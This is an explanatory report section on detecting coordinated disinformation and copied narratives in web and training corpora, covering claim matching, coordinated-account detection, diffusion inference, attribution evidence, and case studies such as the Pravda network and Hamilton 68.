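Better claim matching would not distinguish a disguised copy from an independent report of the same event, because both make the same claims. Metales and colleagues compared AI rewrites of news articles with independent reports of the same events. Depending on the embedding model, the median cosine similarity to the original was 0.89 to 0.98 for the rewrites and 0.84 to 0.94 for the independent reports, so the ranges overlap.

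They had more success with names and numbers. A reporter who covers an event independently usually adds details, such as another witness or a new figure, while a rewrite tends to keep the details of its source. Their test measures the share of details in the later report r that are missing from the earlier report o:

$$N(r\mid o)=\frac{|E(r)\setminus E(o)|}{|E(r)|}$$

Here E is the set of names, dates, numbers and quotations in a report. If a later article contains ten such details and three are new, its score is 0.3. The test labels any article that scores below 0.4 a copy.

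The test caught between 81% and 91% of rewrites by three language models and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. However, the models were told to keep every name and number, which made their rewrites easier to catch. When one model was told to invent extra details, the share caught fell from 91% to 74%. The test also recognised only 11 of 63 reports that real outlets had based on the same source, such as an agency story or an interview.

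The test also has trouble with short posts. The nurse's post contains only two such details, Veldra and March, and both appear in the original, so the test would classify her post as a copy. It would also classify one report as a copy of another if they had the same names and dates, even if in one a minister confirmed something and in the other the minister denied it.

### Tests with newer models

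The bioweapons study used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Waight and colleagues expected larger models to do better. More recent studies test parts of the task, but their scores aren't directly comparable because the studies use different texts and definitions.

Even small models can now judge fairly easily whether two short claims match. *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs* (Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.969 for a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But half of the 1,000 test pairs were matches, so, as with VIGINUM's test, the score is a poor guide to precision in a real collection. Filtering first helps because it removes most of the non-matching pairs that a model could wrongly accept, but the pairs that remain are harder to judge. Judging by its precision, GPT-4o without fine-tuning wrongly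 accepted about a fifth of the non-matching pairs that remained.

Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga also define a match differently, counting two claims as a match if the same fact-check could settle both. A claim and its denial can therefore match. One such pair consisted of a claim that the series *Friends* would stay on Netflix through 2019 and a claim that it would leave after 2018. The models rejected the pair, which counted as an error, although someone tracking a narrative would want them to reject it.

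Whole documents remain much harder to compare than individual clauses. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) tested 14 open models on pairs of news articles, political texts and peer reviews. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, had an F1 of 0.90 when judging whether two given clauses expressed the same information, but only 0.61 when it had to find the shared clauses in two complete texts. For contradictions, which an analyst must detect to separate rebuttals from the claims they answer, F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.49.

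Some of these errors would not matter for tracking narratives. In 23% of the errors that Hossain and Karmaker examined, the model found relevant content but copied the wrong stretch of text or changed the wording. Fine-tuning helped here too, raising an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.41 to 0.60 on shared clauses and from 0.23 to 0.51 on contradictions. Most of the gain came from the first quarter of the training data. Language models produced the reference answers, but human annotators agreed with 83% to 96% of them, depending on the category.

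*FactReview* (2026) describes a design close to the bioweapons method, applied to claims about research papers. A semantic similarity search picks candidate pairs, and a separate step checks whether both statements express the same proposition under the same conditions. An audit of 600 candidates found 96.4% precision and 94.1% recall. The claims in each pair concerned the same paper, which makes matches much easier to find than in a large news collection. The recall figure also excludes any matches that the similarity search missed.

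Some research on "narrative similarity" measures whether stories have similar plots, not whether they make the same claim. Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, asked people and software which of two plot summaries was more like a third, ignoring names, objects and settings. By that standard, the Veldra story would closely resemble one about a bank secretly selling its customers' data. People often disagreed, with agreement of 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The task was unusually hard because the organisers had kept only examples on which two language models disagreed, but even a high score would be little evidence of whether a model can match factual claims.

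Comparing pairs also can't reveal a narrative that appears only once in a collection. In *From Repetition to Recognition*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) tested software that names the narratives in a set of texts without being given a list. With one family of methods, 30% to 62% of the suggested narratives came from a single claim, and human annotators recognised many of these as disinformation narratives. Language models used as judges gave different results from the annotators, so the researchers still recommend human checks.

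### The cost of searching a larger collection

Like clustering, claim comparison needs only the text, so the main obstacle to using it on a pretraining corpus is scale. At the 2024 price, summarising the 2.7 billion pages in one Common Crawl release and listing their claims would cost about $48 million, not including the comparisons. Prices vary widely between models, but even with a cheaper one, comparing every page with every other would mean checking quintillions of pairs.

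An analyst who already knows which claim to look for can avoid most of this work by writing the claim down, using embeddings to find the pages closest to it, and having a language model check only those. The number of comparisons then grows in proportion to the number of pages instead of its square. But this search would find only the narratives that someone thought to look for.

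## Tracing a narrative across outlets and platforms

Matching texts can also show how their publishers are related. Two obscure websites that share forty stories about Veldra are probably related, though websites that share only one may not be. Analysts study these relationships by counting how often publishers' texts match and checking which one tends to publish first.

### Linking publishers that post the same text

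Pacheco, Flammini and Menczer (2020), in *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation*, built a network of accounts from over a million tweets about the White Helmets, volunteer rescue workers in Syria. Russia and its allies had sponsored a campaign that falsely called them terrorists. The researchers linked two accounts if they posted texts with similarity above 0.7 within ten seconds of each other, and kept only accounts with at least two such matches.

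The network exposed a "factory of news websites". Several accounts posted the same headline at the same time, each linking to a different news site. The sites had different names and addresses but identical articles and design. No account looked odd on its own, since people often share headlines.

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out the general method that the White Helmets study applied:

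1. List the items each account shared, such as links, images, hashtags or retweeted posts.
2. Weight the items so that rare ones count more.
3. Link accounts that shared the same items, and use the cosine similarity of their weighted lists as the strength of the link.
4. Keep the strongest links, for example the top 0.5%, and treat accounts that are still connected as a group.

The same steps work for websites if the items are clusters of matching articles. The weight of an item is usually its inverse document frequency. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, calculate it as

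$$\text{idf}=\ln\left(1+\frac{N}{n}\right)$$

where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, a link that 500 of them shared has a weight of 1.1, and one that only 10 shared has a weight of 4.6. Because the cosine formula multiplies the two accounts' weights together, the rare link adds about 18 times as much to the top line.

Step 4 has a weakness, which is that every collection has a top 0.5%, even one without a campaign.

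### Removing links that chance would produce

Suppose 1,000 equally popular stories circulate in a month. Two large sites each publish 500 of them and have 250 in common. Two small sites each publish 10 and have 5 in common. Both pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but the large sites would share about 250 stories even if they picked at random. Small sites picking at random would share 0.1 stories on average, and their chance of sharing five or more would be below one in 100 million.

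Silva and colleagues built a null model that makes this correction. Imagine a table in which each row records one use of an item by one account. Shuffling the items while leaving the accounts in place keeps every account as active and every item as popular as before, but makes the pairing random. (The researchers approximate the shuffle by drawing items at random in proportion to their popularity, which is faster.) They make B = 100,000 random draws for a pair of accounts and count the number, b, that are at least as similar as the real pair. The p-value is then

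$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

and a small value means that chance rarely produces so much similarity.

The correction can change whether a pair of accounts looks suspicious. In data from a Cuban campaign, two pairs each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. The less active pair was suspicious, with a p-value below 0.01, but the more active pair had a p-value above 0.9, so its similarity was lower than chance would usually produce.

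Silva and colleagues tested the method on nine campaigns that platforms had identified, along with ordinary accounts that had posted on related topics at similar times. The best version multiplied the p-values for retweets, hashtags and links, then multiplied the results across all an account's partners. On average, it ranked a campaign account above an ordinary one 75% of the time. The result was close to 100% for a Venezuelan campaign but only 34% for an Iranian one, where the ordinary accounts looked more coordinated than the campaign's. The test also left out about half of the campaign accounts because they had shared too few items to score.

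### Testing other explanations

The shuffle assumes that any account might share any item, whatever its interests. Two football fans who had never met would therefore share more of the same items than the shuffle predicts. To rule out an innocent explanation such as a shared interest, an analyst needs to compare the accounts with others to which the same explanation applies.

To test whether a shared event or interest explains similar activity by different accounts, researchers should compare them with unconnected people who discussed the same subject at the same time. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported that campaigns from thirteen states had deliberately worked together, including those of Cuba and Venezuela. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim against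 ordinary users who had posted on the same topics during the same periods. It made 197 comparisons, covering replies, retweets, shared links, hashtags and similar text. None showed the campaign accounts of two states to be significantly more connected than the ordinary users. For example, retweets seemed to link accounts from Qatar with those from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, but the p-value was 0.49.

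This removes most of the support for the original claim, which relied on interactions between the campaigns and had no comparison group. It doesn't prove that the states never cooperated. Pantè and colleagues also chose the ordinary users by their hashtags, so that group may have had broader or narrower interests than the campaigns did.

Newspapers that subscribe to the same news agency will often print the same stories, so an analyst could apply the null model to the agency's stories alone. If the agency offers 1,000 stories and two sites each print 20 at random, they would have 0.4 stories in common on average. An overlap of 15 would need another explanation, such as a shared owner or an order to print them, unless every subscriber ran those stories.

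Timing can help identify ordinary imitation. Many news sites have a share button that fills in the text of a post, so readers who use it publish identical tweets. Pacheco, Flammini and Menczer checked a *New York Times* headline about the evacuation of White Helmets from Syria. The button's text appeared in eight tweets over more than 16 hours, with no two in the same minute. Accounts using an automation service posted three times as many tweets within one minute. That pattern shows automation but not necessarily a common operator. The researchers also found accounts that retweeted Reuters or RT Arabic within ten seconds, and thought these were probably independent bots trying to gain followers.

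Openly organised activism is the hardest case because the participants really are coordinated, so a good null model should flag them. In tweets from 22 October 2018, about two weeks before the US midterm elections, the largest group that Pacheco, Hui and colleagues detected had 404 accounts. They belonged to users of Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at President Trump from their accounts whenever someone died from gun violence. Comparing a suspected campaign with known activist groups could show whether its behaviour is unusual for activism. The network does not record whether the organisers hid their role.

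### Following a campaign between platforms

Cinus, Minici and Luceri (2024), in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, looked for coordination among Telegram, X and Facebook posts made in May and June 2024 about the US election. They used web links to connect the platforms, since a link is the same everywhere once software has expanded any shortened address. They compared accounts that had shared at least ten different links, ignoring the rarest and most popular links. They then raised the thresholds for similarity and for centrality (how well connected an account is to other well-connected accounts) until only dense groups were left.

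The researchers compared text only within each platform because they considered short posts and long chat messages too different to match reliably. They linked accounts whose same-day posts had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.95 and flagged the most central 0.5% of accounts.

| Platform | Accounts, pages or channels | Posts | Flagged by text | Flagged by text or links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
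| Telegram | 15,537 | 4,309,880 | 57 | 233 |
| X | 178,379 | 6,021,428 | 221 | 764 |
| Facebook | 6,137 | 46,310 | 16 | 25 |

The largest connected group joined Telegram channels to X accounts, while the Facebook accounts were mostly separate. The flagged accounts shared 23,513 links to *The Gateway Pundit*, a far-right American site, and 2,136 links to six Russian state-affiliated sites. Of the Russian links, 2,117 were to the video service Ruptly. Cinus and colleagues present this as possible foreign interference. The links show that the accounts promoted Russian media, but not that anyone in Russia told them to.

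The text and link methods flagged almost entirely different accounts, with an overlap of 1.3% on Telegram, 0.5% on X and zero on Facebook. Accounts flagged by either method are not necessarily part of a covert campaign. All 16 Facebook accounts flagged by text belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning American media network. Cinus and colleagues had no labelled accounts to measure precision against, and they recommend that future work test statistically whether the matches could be artefacts of the data.

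### What gets lost between platforms

Account names are a poor way to link accounts across platforms, because an operator can choose a different name on each. A name can also pass between accounts on one platform. In March 2017, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues saw 23 Twitter accounts take the same handle, one after another, within five days.

Screenshots remove the link and the searchable text. Giglietto, Marino and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated sharing behaviour detection and disinformation campaign modelling methods*, describe software called CooRTweet that can link accounts by matching images or audio. They report that it detected 92% of the known accounts in a campaign dataset from South Korea's intelligence service, but this figure does not measure how often it wrongly flags other accounts.

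Platforms can also withdraw the data. Giglietto and colleagues ran an alert system that began with 1,225 monitored accounts in October 2023 and found 2,126 more. The system stopped in August 2024, when Meta closed CrowdTangle, the tool that supplied its data. Cinus and colleagues had also used CrowdTangle to collect Facebook posts.

Missing posts can make a narrative appear to start in the wrong place. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis compared Telegram with Reddit, they excluded deleted and private posts and left out X because of its access limits. Reddit's public search does not reliably return posts more than about six months old, and it returned nothing for four of the six events in their study. A claim that started on Reddit during one of those four events would have appeared to start on Telegram.

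### Inferring who copied whom

Publishers rarely say where they found a story. *Inferring Networks of Diffusion and Influence* (Gomez-Rodriguez, Leskovec and Krause, 2010) introduced NETINF, an algorithm that infers their sources from publication dates. If site B publishes soon after site A on many different stories, B probably gets material from A, directly or indirectly.

The algorithm starts with a set of cascades, each of which lists the sites that published one story and when. It assumes that every site got the story from exactly one earlier site or from outside the network. It also assumes that copying becomes less likely as the delay grows. In a simplified version, a link from one site to another earns the following score for each story it could explain:

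$$s=\ln\frac{\beta}{\varepsilon}-\frac{\Delta}{\alpha}$$

Here β is the chance that a story passes along a real link, ε is the much smaller chance that it arrives from outside, Δ is the delay, and α sets how quickly copying becomes less likely as Δ grows. If the score is negative, an outside source is the better explanation and the link counts as zero.

Suppose three sites published four stories about Veldra on these days:

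| Story | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 |
| 2 | Day 0 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
| 3 | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 3 |
| 4 | Did not publish | Day 0 | Day 1 |

Let ln(β/ε) be 5 and α be one day, so that a link scores 5 minus the delay in days.

| Possible link | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 | Story 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| B to C | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
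| A to C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

NETINF adds the link from B to C because it raises the total score most. It then recalculates what each remaining link would add. The link from A to B would still add 11, but the link from A to C would add nothing because B better explains C's version of every story. The algorithm therefore infers a chain from A to B to C, although C published after A all three times.

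Finding the best set of links in a large network is computationally intractable, but adding them one at a time is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score. In tests, the algorithm recovered more than 90% of the true links, though some tests used artificial data. *Submodular Inference of Diffusion Networks from Multiple Trees* (2012) describes a later version that considers every possible route a story could have taken, not just the most likely one. It is more accurate than the original when there are few cascades, which would suit an analyst following a single narrative.

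The method can miss coordinated publishing because it links a site only to sites that published the same story earlier. Two sites that publish a story at exactly the same time get no link for that story, even though simultaneous publication is strong evidence of a shared plan.

### Copying among 4,076 news sites

Hanley and colleagues ran NETINF on the 146,212 story clusters described earlier, using each article's publication date. They added links until the gain from each new one levelled off, at 37,670 links.

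Of the articles that the algorithm classed as copied by reliable sites, 60% came from other reliable sites and 10% from unreliable ones. Hanley and colleagues conclude that reliable sites play a large role in setting the agenda. However, reliable sites published about 62% of the articles in the collection and unreliable sites about 9%, so random copying would have produced nearly the same percentages. The result for unreliable sites is harder to attribute to volume, because they got 27% of their copied articles from one another, about three times what random copying would produce.

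The researchers also looked at the 6,762 stories that unreliable sites covered more than either of the other groups did. For these stories, 44% of the copied articles on reliable sites came from unreliable sites. Part of this increase is a result of selecting stories with many possible unreliable sources.

The average time between an article and its supposed copy was 38.4 days, which is very long for news and raises doubt about whether the later articles were copies at all. Some clusters cover broad subjects, such as the Republican primary, so a site that reported a new development in May could count as having copied an article from April.

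NETINF was more useful for finding groups of related sites. Hanley and colleagues applied it to 40,325 stories, mostly from unreliable and mixed-reliability sites, then used the Louvain algorithm to find groups of densely linked sites. One group had 338 sites that appeared to be local newspapers, with names like southindynews.com and northalaskanews.com. A WHOIS search showed that all of them had used the same domain registrar, Epik. This is weak evidence of common ownership, since Epik has many other customers, but the researchers identified a single owner, Metric Media LLC, which publishes automatically generated articles and promotes right-wing views.

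The sites largely repeated the same text, so a copy detector might have found them too. The ownership check mattered because the algorithm alone could not distinguish common ownership from coverage of the same celebrities. The largest of the other groups in the network had 885 mainstream and tabloid sites, which were linked because their top stories were about the Kardashian family.

### Why the first publisher may not be the origin

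Yahoo was the most influential site by the measure that Hanley and colleagues use for originating stories. But Yahoo News is mainly an aggregator that republishes reports from outlets such as Reuters, the BBC and Fox News. It probably ranked first because it republishes many stories quickly.

A missing site can also create a false link. If site B's pages disappeared from the Veldra example, only A would be left to explain C's articles, so NETINF would infer that C copied directly from A. Hanley and colleagues collected only English-language sites, so a story that began on a Russian website would seem to start with whichever English site picked it up first. They also note that unreliable sites often stay online just long enough to pass a story to other platforms.

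An unseen source can produce the same pattern without any copying between the sites. Suppose the contractor emailed each Veldra story to A, B and C, and their editors took different amounts of time to publish it. The dates could match those in the table, and NETINF would infer the same chain. A report of where a story first appeared should therefore name the collection that was searched, especially when the only dates are crawl dates.

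Even an accurate link shows only where a site got its material, not whether the site agreed with it. When Hanley and colleagues mapped the spread of anti-vaccine stories, the reliable site that seemed most influenced by those stories was Science-Based Medicine, which frequently quotes anti-vaccine claims in its own reporting.

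## How analysts review matches and attribute a campaign

Software can match two texts or infer that one site copied another, but an analyst still has to read the results and decide what they mean. Analysts do this in stages and decide who is responsible last, because starting with a suspect makes it tempting to count every page that agrees with the suspect as part of the campaign.

### From seed texts to a written narrative

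The analyst begins with seed texts, which are known examples of the narrative. For the Veldra campaign, the original and the paraphrase would work better together as seeds, because using only the original would favour pages with the same wording. The analyst can use the rebuttal to test the similarity scores. If it scores as close to the original as the paraphrase does, no similarity threshold can separate the rebuttal from the paraphrase, and the analyst will need a method that compares claims.

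To choose a threshold, the analyst reads pages that score close to a possible value, checking how many just above it are false matches and which real matches just below it the search would miss.

Analysts next read a random sample of pages from each cluster, because reading only those nearest the centre would make the cluster look purer than it is. Even if all 30 pages in a sample belong, nearly 10% of the cluster could still be misplaced, since a cluster with that error rate would produce a sample with no errors about one time in 20.

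The sample may show that the algorithm drew the cluster boundaries in the wrong place. In the earlier DP-Means example, a threshold of 0.95 grouped the original with the rebuttal and the paraphrase with the nurse's post. An analyst would merge the two clusters, because both contain the same claim, and then remove the rebuttal. If a cluster mixed the Veldra story with complaints about hospital waiting times, the analyst would split it.

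The analyst then writes the narrative as a sentence that someone else could check a page against, such as "Veldra secretly sends patient records abroad, and the health ministry knows." The definition also needs rules for whether to count borderline pages, such as one that leaves out the ministry or only asks whether the story is true.

Vaguely defined narratives match too many posts. Smith and colleagues describe how Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications and the company Osavul analysed more than 130,000 messages about corruption in Ukraine, posted in the second half of 2023. They identified 86 "incidents", each with at least six messages on a shared theme, and extracted seven pro-Kremlin narratives. One narrative, that Ukraine resells Western weapons, is a specific claim that a reader can look for in a post, but another, that Ukraine is a completely corrupt country, would also fit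 posts by many angry Ukrainians.

### What a second reader adds

A second reader labels the same pages without seeing the first reader's answers. Their disagreements often show where the written definition is unclear. Cohen's kappa measures how much they agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of pages on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. Suppose two readers check 100 pages for the Veldra claim:

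| | Reader B says yes | Reader B says no |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Reader A says no | 5 | 85 |

The two analysts agree on 90 of the 100 pages. But each accepts 10% of the pages, so chance alone would give 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% agreement, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Kappa is low because they agree on only 5 of the 15 pages that at least one of them accepts. They should discuss the ten pages they disagree on, rewrite the definition and test it on new pages.

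An accuracy score is hard to interpret without a second reader. Schneider and colleagues had one person check their filter for manipulative posts, so some of its measured errors may have been differences of opinion. Even high agreement doesn't prove the labels are right, because two readers with the same assumptions can make the same mistake.

### Testing innocent explanations

Before naming anyone, the analyst lists ordinary explanations for the matching pages and checks for the evidence each would predict. If a news agency supplied the text, the agency's own version should exist and predate the copies. If the writers are unconnected critics, their pages should include their own experiences, as the nurse's post does.

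Analysts may infer coordination before ruling out other explanations. Smith and colleagues describe a false story, published by at least 17 Kremlin-linked outlets, that Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers had attacked each other. Three of the outlets published the same text and picture at the same time, which could happen without a plan if they reprint agency stories automatically. Another Russian agency had cited the propagandist Andrey Marochko as its source, but the state news agency Tass published the story before it appeared on his Telegram channel. Smith and colleagues take this order as a sign of central coordination, though Marochko could have spoken to Tass before he posted.

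### Evidence about who is responsible

In *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, Pamment and Smith (2022) sort the evidence for an attribution into three types. Technical evidence consists of traces such as domain registrations, IP addresses and payments. Behavioural evidence concerns how the operators work, including when they post and which false identities they use. Contextual evidence covers the content, the political setting and who benefits. Investigators also have to consider the legal and ethical consequences of naming someone.

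Technical evidence varies greatly in strength. The Russian site fondfbr.ru shares its IP address with about 1,700 other websites, so a match on that address would be very weak evidence. After the European Union banned RT and Sputnik in 2022, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched for replacement sites and required at least two technical matches for each one. The matches included shared IP addresses and shared Google Analytics IDs. A shared analytics ID shows that two sites report visitor numbers to the same account. Requiring two matches is sensible because someone who copies another site's page code can copy its analytics ID by accident.

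Contextual evidence is the easiest kind to collect and to fake. Anyone can write posts that favour Russia, including someone who wants Russia to be blamed for them. *Attributing Endless Mayfly* gives such "false flag" campaigns as one reason to combine several kinds of evidence.

The private data that platforms hold includes account creation dates and email addresses, according to Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2024). Intelligence agencies may learn who gave the orders by intercepting messages or speaking to insiders, but they seldom publish what they know. Pamment and Smith note that 40% of the pages in the Mueller report, from the US inquiry into Russian interference in the 2016 election, contain redactions. The chapter on influence operations has the most redactions.

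Many public attributions repeat someone else's. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports on influence operations. Only 19 made their own attribution, while 26 cited someone else's, 10 added evidence to someone else's and 4 made none. The cited attribution often came from a platform that had not released its technical data. Five reports that blame the same government may therefore all depend on one unpublished finding by Facebook.

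### Stating confidence and the role of a state

Smith and colleagues recommend that investigators give a confidence range for every major claim, along with the types of evidence behind it and the main gaps. They also conclude that a robust attribution needs independent indicators from at least two types of evidence.

Words alone are a poor way to express confidence because the same word can stand for different probabilities. On two of the scales Smith and colleagues compare, 60–79% is "high" confidence and 80% or more is "very high", but in their worked example they label 80% or more "high". The percentages are also judgements rather than measured success rates. Investigators rarely learn the true answer, so they can't check whether their 80% assessments are right 80% of the time.

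A government can also be involved to different degrees. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale that Jason Healey devised for cyberattacks, which includes these levels:

- **State-encouraged:** outsiders run the operation, and the government encourages it as a matter of policy.
- **State-shaped:** outsiders run it with some government support, such as informal coordination.
- **State-coordinated:** the government coordinates the outsiders and gives them technical or tactical help, often secretly.
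- **State-ordered:** the government directs outsiders to act on its behalf.
- **State-executed:** the government uses its own staff and resources.

The investigators place the corruption campaign between state-shaped and state-coordinated, with high confidence. Telegram channels reposted the same material within one to three minutes. On Ukrainian media pages, eleven accounts left 19 comments that matched templates from a Telegram channel called Digital Army of Russia. The narratives resembled Russian state messaging, but the investigators had no payment records or contracts.

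That confidence seems too high. The analysts selected the incidents partly because their narratives matched Kremlin propaganda, so finding the same match again adds little evidence. The comment templates are good evidence of coordination, but volunteers could also run a channel that hands them out. The public evidence is weakest for secret help from the government, which the state-coordinated level requires.

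### How VIGINUM uncovered the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 and called it Portal Kombat. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) says the network has no links to the Russian news outlets of the same name.

VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes how investigators traced a network of websites starting from pravda-fr.com. Four similar sites targeted readers of German, Polish, Spanish and English. All five used the same IP address in Russia, the same page structure and the same outgoing links. The investigators then connected them to 41 more sites, mostly named after Ukrainian cities, through a shared browser icon and neighbouring IP addresses. They searched further from the IP addresses and found 147 older portals aimed at Russian and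 Ukrainian towns, which brought the total to 193 sites.

This shared infrastructure is the main evidence that the sites are coordinated. VIGINUM has "a high degree of confidence" that the five Pravda sites and the 41 city sites belong to the same infrastructure. It is more cautious about the older portals, saying that the shared design and links suggest a common administrator. Registration times show that 30 of the older portals were created within a few minutes on 29 November 2018, which also suggests automation.

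The text of the articles showed that the sites produced nothing original and copied from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and the websites of local institutions. The French articles were easy to trace because pravda-fr.com named its source at the bottom of each one. On its own, matching text would have been weak evidence of a network, since unrelated sites also copy Tass.

The translations were sometimes poor. One French article called the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "The Column". VIGINUM says such mistakes suggest a Russian or Russian-speaking operator. They are better evidence that the source text was Russian, because anyone who ran a Tass article through the same software would get the same mistakes.

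### Who runs the sites

VIGINUM then looked for names connected to the portals. The second part of *Portal Kombat* (2024) reports that archived copies of some older portals carried the logo of TigerWeb, a web development company, beside the Russian for "development and technical support". Earlier copies gave an email address belonging to Yevgeny Shevchenko. Company records identified him as TigerWeb's head and placed the company in Simferopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea.

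These footers appeared only on the older portals, so connecting TigerWeb to the newer sites takes an extra step. TigerWeb's website listed cities where it offered web development, and the entry for Luhansk led to a page whose address contained "lugansk-news.ru". That is one of the 41 city sites, which share infrastructure with the Pravda sites. These connections are strong enough to show that TigerWeb helped create and run the network.

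Signs of who built a website don't show who chose its content or paid for it. A restaurant's website may also carry its developer's logo, and TigerWeb built sites for restaurants. VIGINUM suggested that TigerWeb could be working for an unidentified client.

VIGINUM hypothesized a link between the Pravda network and Inforos, a network that the United States says Russian military intelligence runs. Both networks created few sites between late 2013 and late 2018, and the Pravda sites republished work by a writer for an Inforos-linked site. The slowdown in new sites is particularly weak evidence because, as VIGINUM notes, it could also be explained by Shevchenko taking a job at another company in 2015 and then setting up TigerWeb.

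The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and Shevchenko in 2025 for operating the network, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). The sanctions make the attribution official, but governments often keep the evidence for such decisions secret. Like CopyCop, the network kept operating after it was exposed. EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) found that it had expanded within weeks of VIGINUM's report. It was still publishing in March 2026.

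### Whether the sites aim at AI training data

In its reports, VIGINUM says the network's main objective seems to be to present Russia's invasion favourably and denigrate Ukraine. It describes the sites as another outlet for these messages in countries that have banned RT and Sputnik. Some observers believe the network's purpose is to get pro-Russian text into AI training data, but VIGINUM's reports do not mention this aim.

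The argument that the Pravda sites are aimed at AI starts from how much they publish and how few people read it. The five sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months in 2023, and in November of that year they had about 154,000 visits in total. If they were still publishing at the same rate, that was only about three visits per article.

Low readership could have other explanations, though. Automated copying costs very little, so an operator can keep going with few readers, and a contractor may want large output figures to show a client. The operators also seem to have wanted human readers. VIGINUM found signs that they had optimised the sites for search engines, and pravda-fr.com came top of Google's results for some very specific searches. The older portals date from 2013, long before chatbots trained on web text became popular. However, the operators could have adopted a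 new aim when they launched the Pravda sites in 2023.

A claim that Russia is deliberately targeting AI models needs evidence of intent. Common Crawl has collected pages from the network, but this doesn't show why anyone published them. Better evidence of that intent would be a contract, an instruction to staff, or a design feature that helped AI companies' crawlers but not search engines or readers. An AI developer may want to filter the pages whatever the aim was.

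### The dispute over Hamilton 68

Mistakes in attribution can harm people who merely agree with a campaign. In August 2017, the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a programme of the German Marshall Fund think tank, launched Hamilton 68. This online dashboard showed the topics and links popular among about 600 Twitter accounts that the Alliance connected to Russian influence activities. News organisations often cited the dashboard as evidence of what Russian bots were promoting. The Alliance kept the list of accounts secret.

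Twitter identified the listed accounts from the dashboard's data requests. In January 2023, the journalist Matt Taibbi published the company's internal findings in Racket News' *Move Over Jayson Blair Meet Hamilton*. Only 36 of the 644 accounts had registered in Russia. Twitter staff wrote that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots" and that most belonged to legitimate users, largely in the United States, Canada and Britain. Taibbi called the project a scam that presented ordinary conservative conversation as Russian scheming.

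The operators replied in the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Fact Sheet Hamilton 68 Dashboard 2017 2018*. They said they had never claimed every account was a Russian bot, and that journalists and politicians had ignored their published explanations that some accounts belonged to real users and many were outside Russia. An algorithm had chosen influential accounts from networks that engaged with Russian propaganda, "wittingly or unwittingly". The team had not reviewed every account, because it wanted to study the network as a whole. It kept the names private to protect people from harassment.

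The registration figure doesn't settle the dispute, since a Russian operator can register an account from another country. But the Alliance's own description supports much of the criticism. Its method found accounts that spread or engaged with Russian material, which doesn't show that they took part in a Russian operation. Studying the network as a whole doesn't solve this problem, because if many members were American conservatives, the topics that interested them would appear on the dashboard whether or not Russia was promoting them. Outsiders could not check how often this happened without the list of accounts.

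In May 2023, the *Washington Post* corrected seven articles and a newsletter that had cited the dashboard, according to Fox News' *Matt Taibbi threatened with prison time for 'contradicting' testimony, Democrat claims*. The newspaper said it had wrongly implied that the Russian government or its agents controlled the accounts. The Alliance had closed the dashboard in December 2018 and replaced it with one that tracks only openly attributable accounts.

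An analyst working on a training corpus could repeat the mistake by labelling every page that makes the Veldra claim, including the nurse's, as part of the campaign. Analysts need one label for making the claim and another for belonging to the campaign, and most pages may never qualify for the second.

### Language models as assistants

Language models can help analysts by labelling pages, summarising clusters and drafting explanations. The corruption study used an AI platform that flagged 462 sources as affiliated with Russia and 223 accounts as bots. Analysts supplemented the platform with manual checks, but Smith and colleagues give no error rate for it.

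More measurements exist for content moderation, where reviewers face a similar task. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that Flan-T5 tended to miss abuse, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat tended to label text as abusive when human labellers did not. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets and prompts. These models are now old, and newer ones may have different biases. But a consistent bias doesn't average out over millions of pages, so a model that labels too many pages as matches would make a campaign look larger than it is.

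Several models together can do better than one. In another project that Kath and colleagues describe, three language models voted on whether news text was biased, producing 48,330 labels. Classifiers trained on these labels performed about as well as those trained on experts' labels, and sometimes better. But voting removes only the errors that the models don't share.

Analysts also need to check the summaries that models write. Kath and colleagues cite a study in which models often softened or left out toxic wording when they explained a post. A model that did this with a cluster about Veldra might summarize it as "concerns about data privacy" and omit the accusation that officials were hiding a crime.

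Schneider and colleagues and Waight and colleagues both measured error rates on influence campaigns. Their results suggest that a model can shorten the list of pages for people to read, but that its labels are not reliable enough to use unchecked. To measure the errors on a new collection, a person should label a random sample of both accepted and rejected pages before seeing the model's answers. Kappa can then measure how well the person and the model agree.

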